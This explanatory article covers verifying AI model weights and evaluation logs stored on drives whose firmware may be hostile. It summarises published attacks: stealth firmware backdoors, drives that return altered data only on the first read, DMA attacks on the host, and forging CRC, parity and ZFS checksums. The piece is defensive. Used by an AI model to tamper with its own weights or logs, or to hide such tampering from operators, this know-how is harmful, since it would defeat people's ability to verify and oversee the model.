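# Verifying the integrity of model weights and logs on untrusted drives and controllers

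## What does it mean to verify stored data, and what has to be trusted to do it?

Verifying stored data means checking that the bytes a computer reads back from storage are the bytes an authorised person or program wrote there. Drives, file systems and download tools routinely do this by computing a short value from the data and comparing it with a value computed earlier. For an AI model, the data that matter include the weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves) and the logs that record how it did in tests. The weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

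A drive is a small computer. Its controller chip has processors, memory and firmware (the software built into a device), and the rest of the machine can read the stored data only through that firmware. An attacker who replaces the firmware, as researchers have done on real drives, can make the drive return altered data and report that the data are sound.

The term "storage device" covers the drive, its controller and firmware, and any RAID card (which combines several drives into one) or host adapter through which drives connect to the computer. The host is the processor, memory and operating system of the computer that reads from the storage device. The read path is everything the data pass through between the storage medium and the program or accelerator that uses them.

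### From the flash cell to the GPU

*Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (Cai, Ghose and colleagues, 2017) describes the first part of reading a block of data, such as 4 kilobytes of a weight file, from a solid-state drive. The block is stored in a flash page of 8 to 16 kilobytes, as electric charge in transistors. Charge leaks, cells wear out and operations on neighbouring cells disturb them, so some bits are regularly read incorrectly. The controller repairs them with an error-correcting code, which can handle raw error rates between one bit in a thousand and one in a hundred. A second check in the controller catches corrections that seemed to succeed but failed.

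The controller's firmware also keeps the table that maps the host's addresses to physical locations on the chips, and can move a page without notifying the host. When the host overwrites a block, the firmware writes the new version elsewhere and marks the old page invalid, but the old content stays on the chip until a later clean-up erases it. So whoever controls the firmware can choose which page to return when the host reads a block, and an outdated version may well still be available.

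If a RAID card sits between the drives and the host, its firmware reassembles the block from several drives or reconstructs it from redundant data, and can change it in the process. The block then crosses the PCI Express bus to the host. Faults occur on the bus too. *End-to-end Data Integrity for File Systems* (Zhang, Rajimwale and colleagues, 2010) cites bus controllers that corrupted data or wrongly reported requests as complete.

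The storage device delivers the block by direct memory access (DMA), writing it directly into host memory. Hardware called the IOMMU limits which memory the device can reach. If the operating system leaves the IOMMU off or configures it loosely, a hostile device could overwrite memory well outside its own buffer, including the program that checks the data. Once the block has arrived, the operating system usually keeps it in the page cache, a store of recently read data, and serves later reads from there. While the block is in memory, a faulty memory chip, a buggy driver or anyone with control of the operating system can change it.

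The last step copies the data into the memory of the GPU, the accelerator that runs the model. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect Storage Design Guide* (2025) describes two routes. On the ordinary route, the data first go to a temporary buffer in host memory, and the machine then copies them into GPU memory. With GPUDirect Storage, the DMA engine of a drive, network card or RAID card writes directly into GPU memory. The host processor sets up this transfer but never handles the bytes. To use this route on ordinary file systems, a program must open the file in a mode that bypasses the page cache (Datta, 2021). NVIDIA warns that the direct route brings no benefit when the host processor has to work on the data first, and computing a hash would presumably count as such work. An operator who wants the fastest loading therefore gives up the copy in host memory, which is the one the host would most naturally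 check.

### Check values and the trust they need

Five terms recur in any discussion of integrity.

- A checksum is a short value built to reveal accidental errors. Example: a 32-bit CRC (cyclic redundancy check) misses a random change to a block about once in four billion cases, but anyone who changes the block on purpose can compute a new CRC to match.
- A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length value for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs. Example: SHA-256 reduces a weight file of any size to 256 bits, and a file with one altered weight gives an unrelated result.
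- A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag that only holders of a secret key can compute or check. Example: a host tags each block with a key that never reaches the drive, so the drive cannot produce a valid tag for a block of its own making.
- A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Example: a developer signs a manifest, the list of files and hashes that defines the approved model, and customers can check it but cannot sign a different one.
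- The trusted computing base (TCB) is the set of components that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Example: if a server hashes a file and compares the result with a value from an operator's laptop, the TCB includes the server's processor, memory and software and the laptop, but leaves out the drive.

In the last example, the suspect drive is part of the TCB if the server booted its operating system or loaded its hashing program from that drive and nothing independent checked that software.

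A check can also establish one property of stored data without establishing another. Authenticity means that an authorised party wrote the data and nobody has altered them. Freshness means that the data are the latest version written, and a rollback breaks it by returning an older version that was once valid. A MAC gives authenticity without freshness, because an old block returned with its old tag still passes the check. Availability means that the data can be retrieved at all, which a hash cannot ensure. *Ensuring Data Integrity in Storage* (Sivathanu, Wright and Zadok, 2005) points out that a mismatch does not show whether the data or the stored check value went bad, so the operator may be left with nothing usable.

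Confidentiality, which means keeping outsiders from reading the data, is also a separate property. Signing a weight file does not hide its contents. Encryption does, and Sivathanu and colleagues say it also provides some integrity, since an attacker without the key cannot predict what a change to the encrypted data will do. This does little to protect a model, because the software loading it may accept the resulting noise as weights. A self-encrypting drive encrypts data inside the controller, so it does not protect the data from the controller.

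### Accidents and adversaries

Accidental corruption is well documented. *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008) covered 1.53 million disks in Network Appliance storage systems over 41 months and found about 400,000 blocks that did not match their stored checksums, with no warning from the drive. The blocks were on 3,855 disks, including 0.86% of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.065% of the enterprise disks. The median affected disk had three bad blocks and the worst had 33,000. These were magnetic disks in one company's systems about two decades ago, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's flash drives.

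The kinds of failure probably carry over better. A misdirected write puts data in the wrong place, while a lost write is never made. Bairavasundaram and colleagues knew of cases in which disk firmware had confirmed a lost write as complete. A lost write can leave the old block next to its old checksum, so the checksum still matches. Network Appliance's system caught some of these failures by also recording which file and position each block belonged to, and others only by comparing redundant data across drives. An accidental fault can therefore make a device report falsely and, in effect, roll data back to an earlier version.

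A host with a defective chip might also compute a wrong hash for a sound file. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that defective compute chips pass manufacturing tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow, and that these chips can silently corrupt results. Repeating the check on another machine is a sensible way to guard against such errors.

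Repetition does much less against firmware that an attacker controls. The attacker chooses what to change, so the one-in-four-billion figure for a CRC no longer applies, because the firmware can alter the block and recompute the CRC. Mirrored copies also fail if the attacker can make the same change to all of them. The attacker also chooses when to act, so the firmware could return the genuine file to a program that reads it from start to end, as a hashing program does, and return altered blocks on a later read. A thousand clean test reads can therefore bound the rate of random errors, but not the chance that firmware will alter data when a trigger occurs.

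### Four questions to put to a check

Much confusion about integrity checks comes from naming only the algorithm. A complete description also includes what computes the value, where the reference value is stored, what compares the two, and which copy of the data is checked.

| Check | Who computes | Where the reference sits | Who compares | On which copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC inside a solid-state drive | the controller | on the same flash | the controller | data inside the controller |
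| Block checksum in the ZFS file system | the host | in another block on the same drive | the host | the block as it arrives from the drive |
| SHA-256 against a signed manifest | the host | away from the drive | the host | the bytes that the hashing program read |

It is easy to overlook which copy of the data a check covers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ZFS, a file system from Sun Microsystems that stores each block's checksum in the block that points to it. When they flipped random bits in blocks on disk, ZFS detected every corruption. Then they flipped a bit in a file's data after ZFS had loaded the block into the page cache, and read the file again. ZFS returned the bad data because it verifies a block when it reads it from disk, but not when it later reads it from the cache. Writes were worse, because if the bit flipped in memory before ZFS had saved the block, ZFS computed a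 new checksum over the damaged data and every later check passed.

An example shows why the other three questions matter. Let W be the approved weight file, W′ a version in which an attacker has changed a few weights, and h the SHA-256 hash of W. The drive holds both W and W′.

Suppose first that the host sends h to the drive and requests a comparison. The drive's firmware can answer "match" without hashing anything. Requiring the full hash does not help, because the firmware can store h and repeat it. The host can rule out a stored answer by sending a fresh random number r and requesting the hash of r followed by the file. However, the firmware can still compute the correct reply from W and then deliver W′ to the program that loads the model, so the exchange shows at most that the drive has access to W.

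Now suppose the host reads the file into its own memory, computes the hash there with the same algorithm as before, and compares it with a copy of h from a signed manifest. To pass off W′, the attacker needs a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as the original, and finding one takes on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts by any known general method. If the host had instead taken h from an unsigned text file on the same drive as the weights, the check would again be worthless, because the firmware could supply both W′ and its hash.

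Even when the host computes the hash itself, verification covers only the bytes it hashed. If the loading program then reads the file from the drive again, the drive may return different bytes. The interval between verifying data and using them is called the check-then-use gap.

### The end-to-end argument

The general reason to check data at the point of use comes from computer networking. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) considers a program that moves a file from computer A's disk to computer B's disk without damage. The disk may return wrong data, software may copy the data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may briefly malfunction, the network may drop or change packets, and either computer may crash. Even with a perfect network, the program must guard against the other threats, so it has B read the finished copy back from disk, recompute its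 checksum and send the checksum to A for comparison with the original's. This check also detects damage caused by the network, so correctness doesn't depend on the network being perfect.

They give the example of a network at M.I.T. that protected packets with a checksum on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed this made transmission reliable, but the checksum didn't cover data while a gateway copied it between internal buffers. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes during this copying, about once in every million bytes. Over time it damaged source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. A drive controller or RAID card can corrupt data in the same way if checks cover the data on either side of it but not inside it.

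Low-level checks are still useful under this argument. Saltzer and colleagues call it a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and they defend lower-level error correction on grounds of performance. If each 4-kilobyte block of a weight file independently went wrong once in a hundred million reads, a one-terabyte file of some 244 million blocks would arrive intact only about 9% of the time. A host that could only hash the whole file and start again would spend most of its time retrying. The drive's own error correction is therefore useful even to an operator who does not trust the drive.

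The file-transfer example, however, assumes accidental failures. It stores the checksum with the file, which is adequate for a faulty disk but useless against one whose firmware rewrites both. Reading a copy back from the drive also doesn't prove that the flash holds it, because a modern controller can return the data from its own memory. The paper discusses attackers separately and more briefly, in a passage on encrypted networks, where it argues that the application must still check the authenticity of messages itself.

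How much a check covers also depends on where it happens. Model weights end up in the memory from which the GPU computes. If the host hashes its own buffer, the check covers everything except the final copy from that buffer to GPU memory, which still has to be trusted. If the weights go directly from the drive to the GPU, checking the bytes in use would have to happen in GPU memory or after reading them back from it.

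### Weights, checkpoints and logs

Finished weights are the easiest data to verify. A developer writes them once and servers read them many times, so one set of hashes computed at release works for the life of the model. Freshness matters only when a newer release replaces an older one, because the operator then needs to know which of two authentic models is approved.

A training run keeps saving new checkpoints, which are states of the model from which the run can resume after a failure. Large runs fail often. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Each new checkpoint needs a new reference value, computed before the data leave the host and kept where the drive cannot alter it. Earlier checkpoints remain authentic, so a hash or signature alone cannot reveal that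 a drive has returned an older checkpoint instead of the latest one.

An evaluation log records the prompts, outputs, tool calls, scores and settings of a model test. The log grows as entries are added, so a hash of the whole file is out of date as soon as the next entry arrives. Truncating the log is a form of rollback, because it restores a version that was complete and correct earlier. An operator can usually replace a damaged weight file with a new copy from the developer, but the suspect drive may hold the only record of a test run, and running the test again may produce different outputs.

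## What can a compromised drive or controller do to the data it returns?

Compromised firmware can change data when the host writes it or when the host reads it back, and researchers have demonstrated both. A change made during a write leaves the altered bytes on the medium, where a later inspection may find them, while a change made during a read can leave the stored copy untouched. A drive on the PCI Express bus may also be able to write to host memory unrelated to the transfer, and so attack the computer that is checking the drive.

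### Altering blocks as the host writes them

In *Implementation and Implications of a Stealth Hard-Drive Backdoor* (2013), Zaddach, Kurmus and colleagues used public information and reverse engineering to modify the firmware of an ordinary commercial hard drive. The drive had its own ARM processor and loaded its main firmware from an area of the magnetic disks that users cannot reach. The researchers packaged their changes as a firmware update that the manufacturer's tool would install. Malware with administrator rights on the host could also install such an update, so an attacker would not need physical access to the drive.

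This drive holds incoming data in its own memory and confirms a successful write to the host before moving the data to the magnetic disks. The researchers inserted code that ran after that confirmation, just before the move. The code looked for a marker at the start of each block and, when it found one, replaced the block's contents.

A noticeable loss of speed might have exposed the change. Over 30 runs, writing a 100-megabyte file without the host's file cache averaged 37.57 megabytes per second with the modified firmware and 37.91 with the original. This 0.9% difference was smaller than the effect of changing the cable between the drive and the computer. With the file cache on, the researchers could not tell the two firmware versions apart. The test data presumably contained no markers, so these figures measure the slowdown from looking for one, and replacing many blocks might be slower.

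Reading was less successful. The modified firmware could fetch a block from elsewhere on the disk but became unstable when it did so several times in a row, so the researchers tested data theft in QEMU, a program that emulates a computer and its drive.

The emulated server ran a web forum. An attacker posted a comment containing the marker and a block number, and the emulated drive stored the contents of that block in place of the comment. The attacker then opened the comment to read the block. With 500 comments, the attacker could retrieve data at 74 kilobytes per second. A program using this channel retrieved the server's password file in 40 seconds on average. It needed nine queries to read the partition table and follow the file system's records to the file. A drive receives requests for block numbers, not file names, but it also stores the records that link files to blocks, so an attacker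 could find a weight file in the same way unless the host encrypts the file system.

A host can detect a replacement made during writing if it hashes the file before saving it, then later reads it back from the drive and compares the hashes. If a server instead saves a downloaded model without hashing it, and an operator later computes the reference hash from the copy on the drive, the reference will match the altered file if the drive changed it during saving.

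A check made too soon can also miss tampering, because the host may read its own cached copy instead of the data on the drive. In the forum test, the original comments kept appearing until the server had cleared them from its page cache. This took 9.7 seconds on a machine with 1 gigabyte of memory, even with the attacker posting dummy comments to speed it up. A server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory could keep a file cached for much longer.

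Zaddach and colleagues proposed, but did not build, a check in which the operating system picks cached blocks at random, reads the same blocks from the drive and compares the two copies. This should catch a drive that has discarded the original data, but firmware that kept both versions could evade it by returning the original for a while after each write.

### Returning altered data on the first read

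For *Pandora's Box in Your SSD*, Wertenbroek and Dassatti (2024) built a malicious drive called eNVMe. It uses NVMe, the protocol most current solid-state drives use to communicate over PCI Express. Its open-source firmware is based on Linux and works on several kinds of hardware with a PCI connection. Because the researchers wrote the firmware themselves instead of breaking into a manufacturer's, their results show what a host will accept from an NVMe drive, but not how hard it would be to compromise a particular commercial model.

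In one attack, the device returned an altered version of a program the first time the host read it and the genuine version on later reads. The host runs the altered copy, but anyone who later hashes the file, or moves the drive to a clean computer and copies everything on it, receives the genuine bytes. The hash matches because the stored program never changed. Even if every block on the drive matches a backup, the machine may have run altered software. The best remaining evidence would be in the host's memory, where the page cache may still hold the altered copy, but a restart erases it.

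The demonstration used a program, but a drive handles weights the same way, as numbered blocks. The attacker also chooses the order in which the drive returns genuine and altered data. Reversing the demonstration's order would let the drive return genuine data when the blocks are checked and altered data when they are used.

The drive probably has room to store the second version. According to Srinivasan (2025), in *Security and Forensics*, solid-state drives reserve 7 to 28% of their flash for the controller, and the host cannot normally see this space. On a drive with 4 terabytes of flash, 7% is 280 gigabytes, which is larger than many complete models. The controller needs some of that space for housekeeping, but storing a thousand altered 4-kilobyte blocks takes only 4 megabytes.

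Wertenbroek and Dassatti also suggest, but did not implement, a device that recognises the pattern of reads a computer makes when it starts up. The idea is plausible because a computer reads much the same files in much the same order at each start, whereas a forensic copy usually runs from the first block to the last. A drive that could distinguish the two could return altered operating system files only during startup, so an investigator would get a clean copy even on the first attempt. It is unclear how reliably firmware could do this, since software updates change the pattern. Loading a weight file would probably be harder to distinguish from hashing it, because both may read the file from start to end.

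### Attacking the host through DMA

The host gives an NVMe drive a memory address for each DMA transfer, but malicious firmware can access other addresses unless the IOMMU blocks them. Wertenbroek and Dassatti used eNVMe to find several ways a malicious NVMe drive can attack Linux and Windows machines.

An attack through DMA can defeat even a host that hashes the weight file itself and compares the result with h from a signed manifest. A drive that can write anywhere in host memory could overwrite the host's copy of h or make the hashing program always report a match, so it doesn't need a second file with the same hash. It could also alter the weights in memory after the comparison. A drive with this access belongs in the trusted computing base, even if the operator left it out.

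Encryption by the host is vulnerable to the same attack because, as Zaddach and colleagues pointed out, a drive with access to main memory could read the encryption key there. They concluded that disk encryption stops a backdoor like theirs only if the drive does not manage the keys and cannot use DMA to reach main memory. In 2013, they thought this combination was uncommon. Many computers had an IOMMU, but operators rarely turned it on because it slowed the machine.

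Wertenbroek and Dassatti revisited the question in November 2024, examining default IOMMU settings and ways around the protection. Their findings give an operator little reason to assume that a machine is protected just because its processor has an IOMMU. The firmware has to enable the IOMMU, and the operating system has to use it to confine each device. Vendors may have changed their defaults since then, so an operator has to check the setting on each machine.

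Even an active IOMMU can leave memory exposed to a hostile drive. It grants access in whole pages, typically 4 kilobytes, so a drive with permission to use a small buffer can also reach anything else on the same page. Some PCI Express devices can translate addresses themselves and mark their requests as already translated. A hostile drive could claim to be such a device, and if the system accepts translated requests from it, the IOMMU may let them through without checking them.

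### Getting past firmware signatures

These attacks assume that the attacker already controls the firmware. Manufacturers can make that harder by designing drives to accept only firmware with a valid digital signature. In 2013, Zaddach and colleagues found evidence of signed firmware in some RAID controllers and USB sticks, but considered these exceptions. More manufacturers may have adopted signatures since then, but signed-firmware designs vary widely in strength.

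The Phison S11, a controller common in budget solid-state drives, has weak protection against altered firmware. *Drive Firmware Security*, a technical analysis of the chip, lists 20 drive models that use it, from brands including Kingston, Seagate, PNY and Toshiba. Firmware files for the S11 can include an RSA signature, but the public key that the drive uses to verify it comes in the same file, so anyone can alter the firmware and sign it with their own key. Taking a weight file's reference hash from the suspect drive is the same mistake. The drive also accepts files with no signature. Each time it starts, its boot code checks the firmware only with a 32-bit checksum, which an attacker can recompute.

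Deeg (2022), of the security company SySS, found a similar weakness in Verbatim's Executive Fingerprint Secure SSD, an encrypted USB drive. The chip between the USB port and the SSD verified its own firmware only with a 16-bit CRC, so an attacker with physical access, for example while the drive was being shipped to the buyer, could install altered firmware and update the CRC to match. Deeg first reported the problem to the manufacturer in February 2022 and knew of no fix when he published the finding that June.

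These are consumer products, so they are weak evidence about the drives in an AI data centre, but data-centre firmware has flaws too. Solidigm, which makes solid-state drives for data centres, revised its security advisory in March 2025 and June 2026, with information on the firmware versions that fix the vulnerabilities. These revisions do not by themselves show that any of the flaws would have let an attacker replace the firmware or alter stored data.

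Signatures also have a more general limit: a drive normally checks them only when it installs or loads firmware. If the genuine firmware has a suitable bug, an attacker who can send commands to the drive may be able to take it over while it is running. Zaddach and colleagues warned that such bugs would probably be easy to exploit, because the firmware they analysed had none of the usual modern protections against exploitation. TechPowerUp's *Crucial MX500 SSD Firmware M3CR046 Vulnerable to Buffer Overflow Attacks* (2024) describes a possible example, in which certain commands from the host write past the end of a buffer in a popular consumer drive. The reported consequence is leaked data, not an attacker's code running on the controller.

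| Route to a malicious drive | Would a properly enforced signature stop it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Install altered firmware through the normal update process | Yes | Zaddach and colleagues did this on a real hard drive; the Phison S11 check does not prevent it |
| Rewrite the firmware chip with physical access | Only if fixed code in the controller also checks the signature at every start | Deeg showed it on the Verbatim drive |
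| Exploit a bug in genuine firmware while it runs | No | An overflow in the Crucial MX500, without a demonstrated takeover |
| Put an attacker's own device in place of the drive | No | Wertenbroek and Dassatti built such a device |
| Sign altered firmware with the manufacturer's stolen key | No | Zaddach and colleagues argue from thefts of other vendors' signing certificates |

A properly enforced firmware signature makes a remote attack much harder, because an attacker with administrator rights on the host can't just install a modified update. They need either the manufacturer's signing key or a bug in that particular firmware. Someone with physical access to the hardware has an easier option, which is to swap in a different device. The replacement would still have to look and perform like the original, which is probably harder to achieve for a fast data-centre drive than for a USB stick.

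The analysis takes skill but doesn't require the resources of a government agency. Zaddach and colleagues judged in 2013 that their attack was within reach of moderately funded criminals and academic researchers. More recently, Miceli (2026) explained in *HDD Firmware Hacking Part 1*, on his blog I Code 4 Coffee, that he wanted to change a hard drive's firmware to exploit a race condition, a flaw that depends on the timing of operations, in the Xbox 360 games console. He extracted, analysed and modified firmware without help from AI, and says he used AI in later work to help with the analysis and identify an unfamiliar processor design. According to Hackaday's *Hacking Hard Drive Firmware* (2026), he started with three hard drives and one solid-state drive and found little earlier work to build on, some of it out of date. His work suggests that a determined individual can modify the firmware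 on some drives, but it doesn't establish that the same person could defeat a data-centre drive that verifies its firmware at every start.

Rented machines deserve particular care because a previous customer may have tampered with the drive. Zaddach and colleagues describe an attacker who leases a dedicated server for a short time, installs malicious drive firmware and returns the server. The next customer receives the altered drive, and formatting it or reinstalling the operating system does not remove the firmware. The same could happen with a rented GPU server if customers get enough access to update its drive firmware.

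These demonstrations all concern single drives. Mirroring data across uncompromised drives would not help against a compromised RAID card, because the card's firmware controls which copy it returns and whether it reports a difference between copies.

### Known use and unknown frequency

The best documented case outside a laboratory is in Kaspersky's *Equation Group* (2015), which describes a highly capable espionage group active since at least 2001. Kaspersky, a security company, recovered two versions of a module that rewrites drive firmware, apparently compiled in 2010 and 2013. The older version supported six categories of drive and the newer one 12, including products from Western Digital, Seagate, Samsung, Toshiba and Micron. The module reprogrammed drives using many commands that the manufacturers had not documented. Antiy Labs, another security company, published its own analysis in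 *A Trojan That Can Modify the Hard Disk Firmware*.

According to Kaspersky, the module kept the attackers' code on the drive when the owner formatted it or reinstalled the operating system, and gave the attackers access to a hidden storage area. Neither use involves changing the files that the drive returns to its owner. The case shows that attackers have replaced the firmware on several makes of drive in real attacks, but the evidence that firmware can alter data still comes from research. An attacker with that much control over a drive could presumably also alter the data it returns.

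The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, noted that a former employee of the US National Security Agency had told Reuters that the agency developed the malware. This evidence about who ran the group comes from a single anonymous source.

Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group worldwide but identified only a few targeted with the firmware module. Its *Indestructible malware by Equation cyberspies is out there* says the company did not expect the technique to become common. The count is reasonable evidence that the group used the module sparingly, but poor evidence of how many drives carry malicious firmware today, because it is more than a decade old and covers one group as seen by one company.

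The number of known cases also depends on how often anyone can inspect a drive's firmware. Kaspersky researcher Costin Raiu wrote in a comment on Securelist, the company's research site, that there was a standard way to write drive firmware but none to read it back. A drive might offer a command that reports on its firmware, but the suspect firmware would produce the report. Kamluk, another Kaspersky researcher, told Threatpost that an expert would have to remove the drive and extract the firmware, and that very few people could then recognise malicious code in it. Srinivasan made a similar point about solid-state drives in 2025, adding that analysts have to repeat the reverse engineering for each manufacturer and firmware version.

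Reinstalling the official firmware does not guarantee a clean drive either. In the same discussion on Securelist, Raiu said that updates leave some areas of the firmware unchanged, and that in one case an update failed because the drive already had the latest version. Kaspersky concluded that it was easier and cheaper to discard a suspect drive and buy a new one.

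## Do checks computed by the storage device protect against the device itself?

No, because an attacker who controls a drive's firmware also controls every value the firmware computes and the result of every comparison it makes. These checks work well against worn flash cells and misplaced writes, and flash storage would be unusable without some of them. A check value stored on the drive can protect against the drive itself if the host computes it with a key the drive never receives.

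| Check | Who computes | Where the reference sits | Who compares | On which copy | Does it stop malicious firmware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting code | the controller | on the same flash | the controller | data inside the controller | No |
| Verify command or health report | the controller | on the drive | the controller | data inside the controller | No |
| Parity on a RAID card | the card | on the drives | the card | data inside the card | Not on the card; sometimes on one drive |
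| Protection information from the controller | the controller | beside the data | the controller | data inside the controller | No |
| Protection information from the host | the host | beside the data | the controller and the host | the block as it arrives from the drive | No |
| ZFS or btrfs checksum | the host | elsewhere on the same drive | the host | the block as it arrives from the drive | Not if the firmware also rewrites the checksums |
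| Hash computed by the drive | the controller | possibly off the drive | the host | data inside the controller | No |
| MAC computed by the host | the host | beside the data | the host | the block as it arrives from the drive | Yes, except for an old block with its old tag |

### Error correction, verify commands and health reports

A drive's error-correcting code uses no secret, so the firmware can alter a block before storing it and compute a valid code for the altered version. It can also bypass the code by altering the block after decoding it.

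The host can also tell a drive to check its own data. NVM Express' *NVM Command Set Specification* (2024), part of the NVMe standard, defines a Verify command for this. The host specifies a range of blocks, the controller reads and checks them, and the host receives a status code but none of the data. The host can require the controller to write any cached data to flash first, so that the check covers the permanent copy. This can find decaying blocks with little overhead, but malicious firmware can report success without reading anything.

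The specification requires the drive to include verified data in its health log's total for data read. An operator could therefore check whether that total rises after a Verify command, but the firmware also maintains the log and could falsify both the total and the error counts.

With a Compare command, the host sends its own copy of a block, and the controller compares it with the stored one. This is closer to a real check because the reference copy comes from the host, but the controller can still report a false match. It can also return different data when the host later reads the block.

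### RAID parity

RAID parity lets an array rebuild the data on a failed drive. In the simplest scheme, three drives hold data blocks D₁, D₂ and D₃, and a fourth holds the parity block P = D₁ ⊕ D₂ ⊕ D₃. The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which gives 1 in each bit position where an odd number of the inputs have a 1. If the second drive fails, the array recovers D₂ as P ⊕ D₁ ⊕ D₃.

Anyone who can write both the data and the parity can keep them consistent. A compromised RAID card that changes data block D₂ to D₂ ⊕ Δ can also change the parity P to P ⊕ Δ, so the parity check still passes.

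If only one drive is malicious and the RAID card is sound, parity can reveal the change. But RAID systems generally read just the data they need and compare it with parity only during periodic scans, when the drive could return the genuine block. A mismatch in single parity also doesn't show which drive returned the wrong data, though a second parity value, Q, can identify one bad drive. Neither helps much if the attacker has compromised most of the array, which is plausible when every drive is the same model with the same firmware.

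### Protection information

Many data-centre drives support protection information, a few extra bytes that accompany each block between the host and the drive. T10's *SBC 32 Byte Commands for End-to-End Data Protection*, a proposal for the SCSI standard, sets out eight bytes in three fields:

- The guard is a 2-byte CRC of the block's data.
- The application tag is a 2-byte value chosen by software on the host.
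- The reference tag is a 4-byte value that normally comes from the block's address, so a block from the wrong address fails the check.

NVM Express uses the same layout and adds two longer formats for drives with blocks of at least 4 kilobytes. These can split the space after the application tag between the reference tag and a storage tag, another value for the host's own use.

| Format | Guard | Application tag | Storage and reference tags | Random corruptions missed | Changes missed if firmware recomputes the guard |
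|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit guard | 2 bytes | 2 bytes | 4 bytes | 1 in 65,536 | all |
| 32-bit guard | 4 bytes | 2 bytes | 10 bytes | 1 in 4.3 billion | all |
| 64-bit guard | 8 bytes | 2 bytes | 6 bytes | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | all |

Longer reference tags are useful on large drives. A 32-bit tag repeats every 2³² blocks, or 16 tebibytes with 4-kilobyte blocks, so two blocks that far apart have the same tag. A 48-bit tag doesn't repeat until one exbibyte. Busch (2022), in *64-bit data integrity field support*, submitted code to let Linux use the 64-bit guard with 48-bit reference tags.

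One bit in each read or write command, PRACT, determines whether the host or the controller generates the protection information. If PRACT is 0, the host generates it before a write and the controller checks it on arrival. On a read, the controller checks it again and returns it with the data, so the host can check it too. If PRACT is 1, the controller generates the protection information on a write. On a read, the controller checks it and, in the usual configuration, removes it before the block reaches the host. Other bits in the command select which fields the controller checks.

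By default, the Linux kernel generates protection information for any drive that advertises support and verifies it on reads, according to *File system checksum offload* (Petersen, 2025). The kernel does this in its block layer, which sits between file systems and device drivers, so the guard covers the driver, the controller and the cable, and the host makes the last check.

The standards also allow a block's application tag to turn checking off. If the tag is FFFFh, the largest 16-bit value, the controller skips every check on that block in the two modes that check the reference tag. Blocks that the host has never written come back with this tag, unless the host has asked for an error instead. T10 defines the same exception for SCSI reads. If the host's software also skips checks on blocks with this tag, malicious firmware could return altered data tagged FFFFh without computing a CRC.

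The committee released revision 1.2 of the specification in August 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2025* (2025). A fix to the Linux kernel's *nvme* driver quotes the revision's rule for PRACT set to 1, under which the controller still inserts a computed CRC as the guard.

### Why a longer CRC does not help

A CRC treats a block as a long polynomial F(x) whose coefficients are the block's bits. For the 64-bit guard, the sender multiplies F(x) by x⁶⁴ and divides by a fixed polynomial G(x), which the specification publishes. The guard is the remainder R(x). The receiver repeats the division and accepts the block if the remainders agree. (The real procedure also uses a fixed starting value and inverts some bits, but these steps are public too.)

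A random change to the block produces an unrelated remainder, so it has about one chance in 2⁶⁴ of going unnoticed. But firmware that replaces F(x) with F′(x) can divide x⁶⁴F′(x) by G(x), as the sender did, and store the remainder as the new guard. The check then always passes, however long the guard is.

An attacker can defeat the guard even if it is kept where the drive can't change it. Adding any multiple of G(x) to F(x) leaves the remainder, and therefore the CRC, unchanged. A 4-kilobyte block holds 2,048 weights of 16 bits each. The attacker can change one weight as desired, then restore the original CRC by adjusting the lowest bits of about 64 others. Those adjustments would probably have little effect on the model. A SHA-256 hash kept off the drive stops this attack.

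A MAC solves the problem even though its tag is stored on the suspect drive. The host computes the tag from the block's data, its address and a secret key, stores it next to the block and recomputes it on every read. Without the key, the firmware can only guess the tag, and a guess at a 64-bit tag has a 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ chance of being right. A 64-bit CRC misses random errors at the same rate, but it uses no secret key, so the firmware can compute a valid CRC for altered data.

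NVMe has room for such a tag, because the specification lets a drive offer a metadata area with each block and does not restrict what the host stores there. Part of that area holds protection information, which must be in a format the disk understands, according to the Linux kernel documentation, so a MAC cannot replace the guard itself. The controller does not have to understand the rest of the area, so the MAC can go there. A 16-byte tag on every 4-kilobyte block adds about 4 gigabytes to a one-terabyte weight file. On drives without a metadata area, software such as Linux's dm-integrity can store tags in ordinary blocks.

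When the host computes a MAC tag for a block, it must include the block's address, because the drive could otherwise return a valid block and tag from another part of the file. The host must also keep the key out of the drive's reach, which requires an IOMMU that blocks unauthorised DMA. Petersen explained in a related discussion that some RAID devices calculate parity over the data alone, while others include the metadata. An array that calculates parity over the data alone may be unable to rebuild the host's MAC tags after a drive fails.

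### ZFS and btrfs

ZFS and the Linux file system btrfs do better on the four questions than a drive's own checks. The host computes and compares the checksums, and both file systems store them apart from the data, btrfs in a separate checksum tree. Storing them separately also catches many lost writes, because the old block doesn't match the newer checksum.

Firmware can forge the checksums because they are stored on the same drive as the data and use no secret key. Suppose it wants to replace a data block B₀ in ZFS. The pointer block B₁ contains the hash of B₀, the next block B₂ contains the hash of B₁, and so on up to a root block that the host finds at a known location on the drive. The firmware replaces B₀, puts the new hash into B₁, puts the hash of the new B₁ into B₂, and continues to the root. It then recomputes the root's own checksum. If each pointer block holds 1,000 pointers, three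 levels are enough for a billion data blocks, so the firmware only has to compute a few hashes.

Using SHA-256 instead of a simpler checksum in ZFS doesn't help against this attack. The attacker doesn't need to find two blocks with the same hash, because they store a correct new hash for every block they alter. The attack takes even less work on btrfs, because its metadata blocks carry their own checksums. The firmware can change the data, update the matching entry in the checksum tree and recompute the checksum of the block containing that entry.

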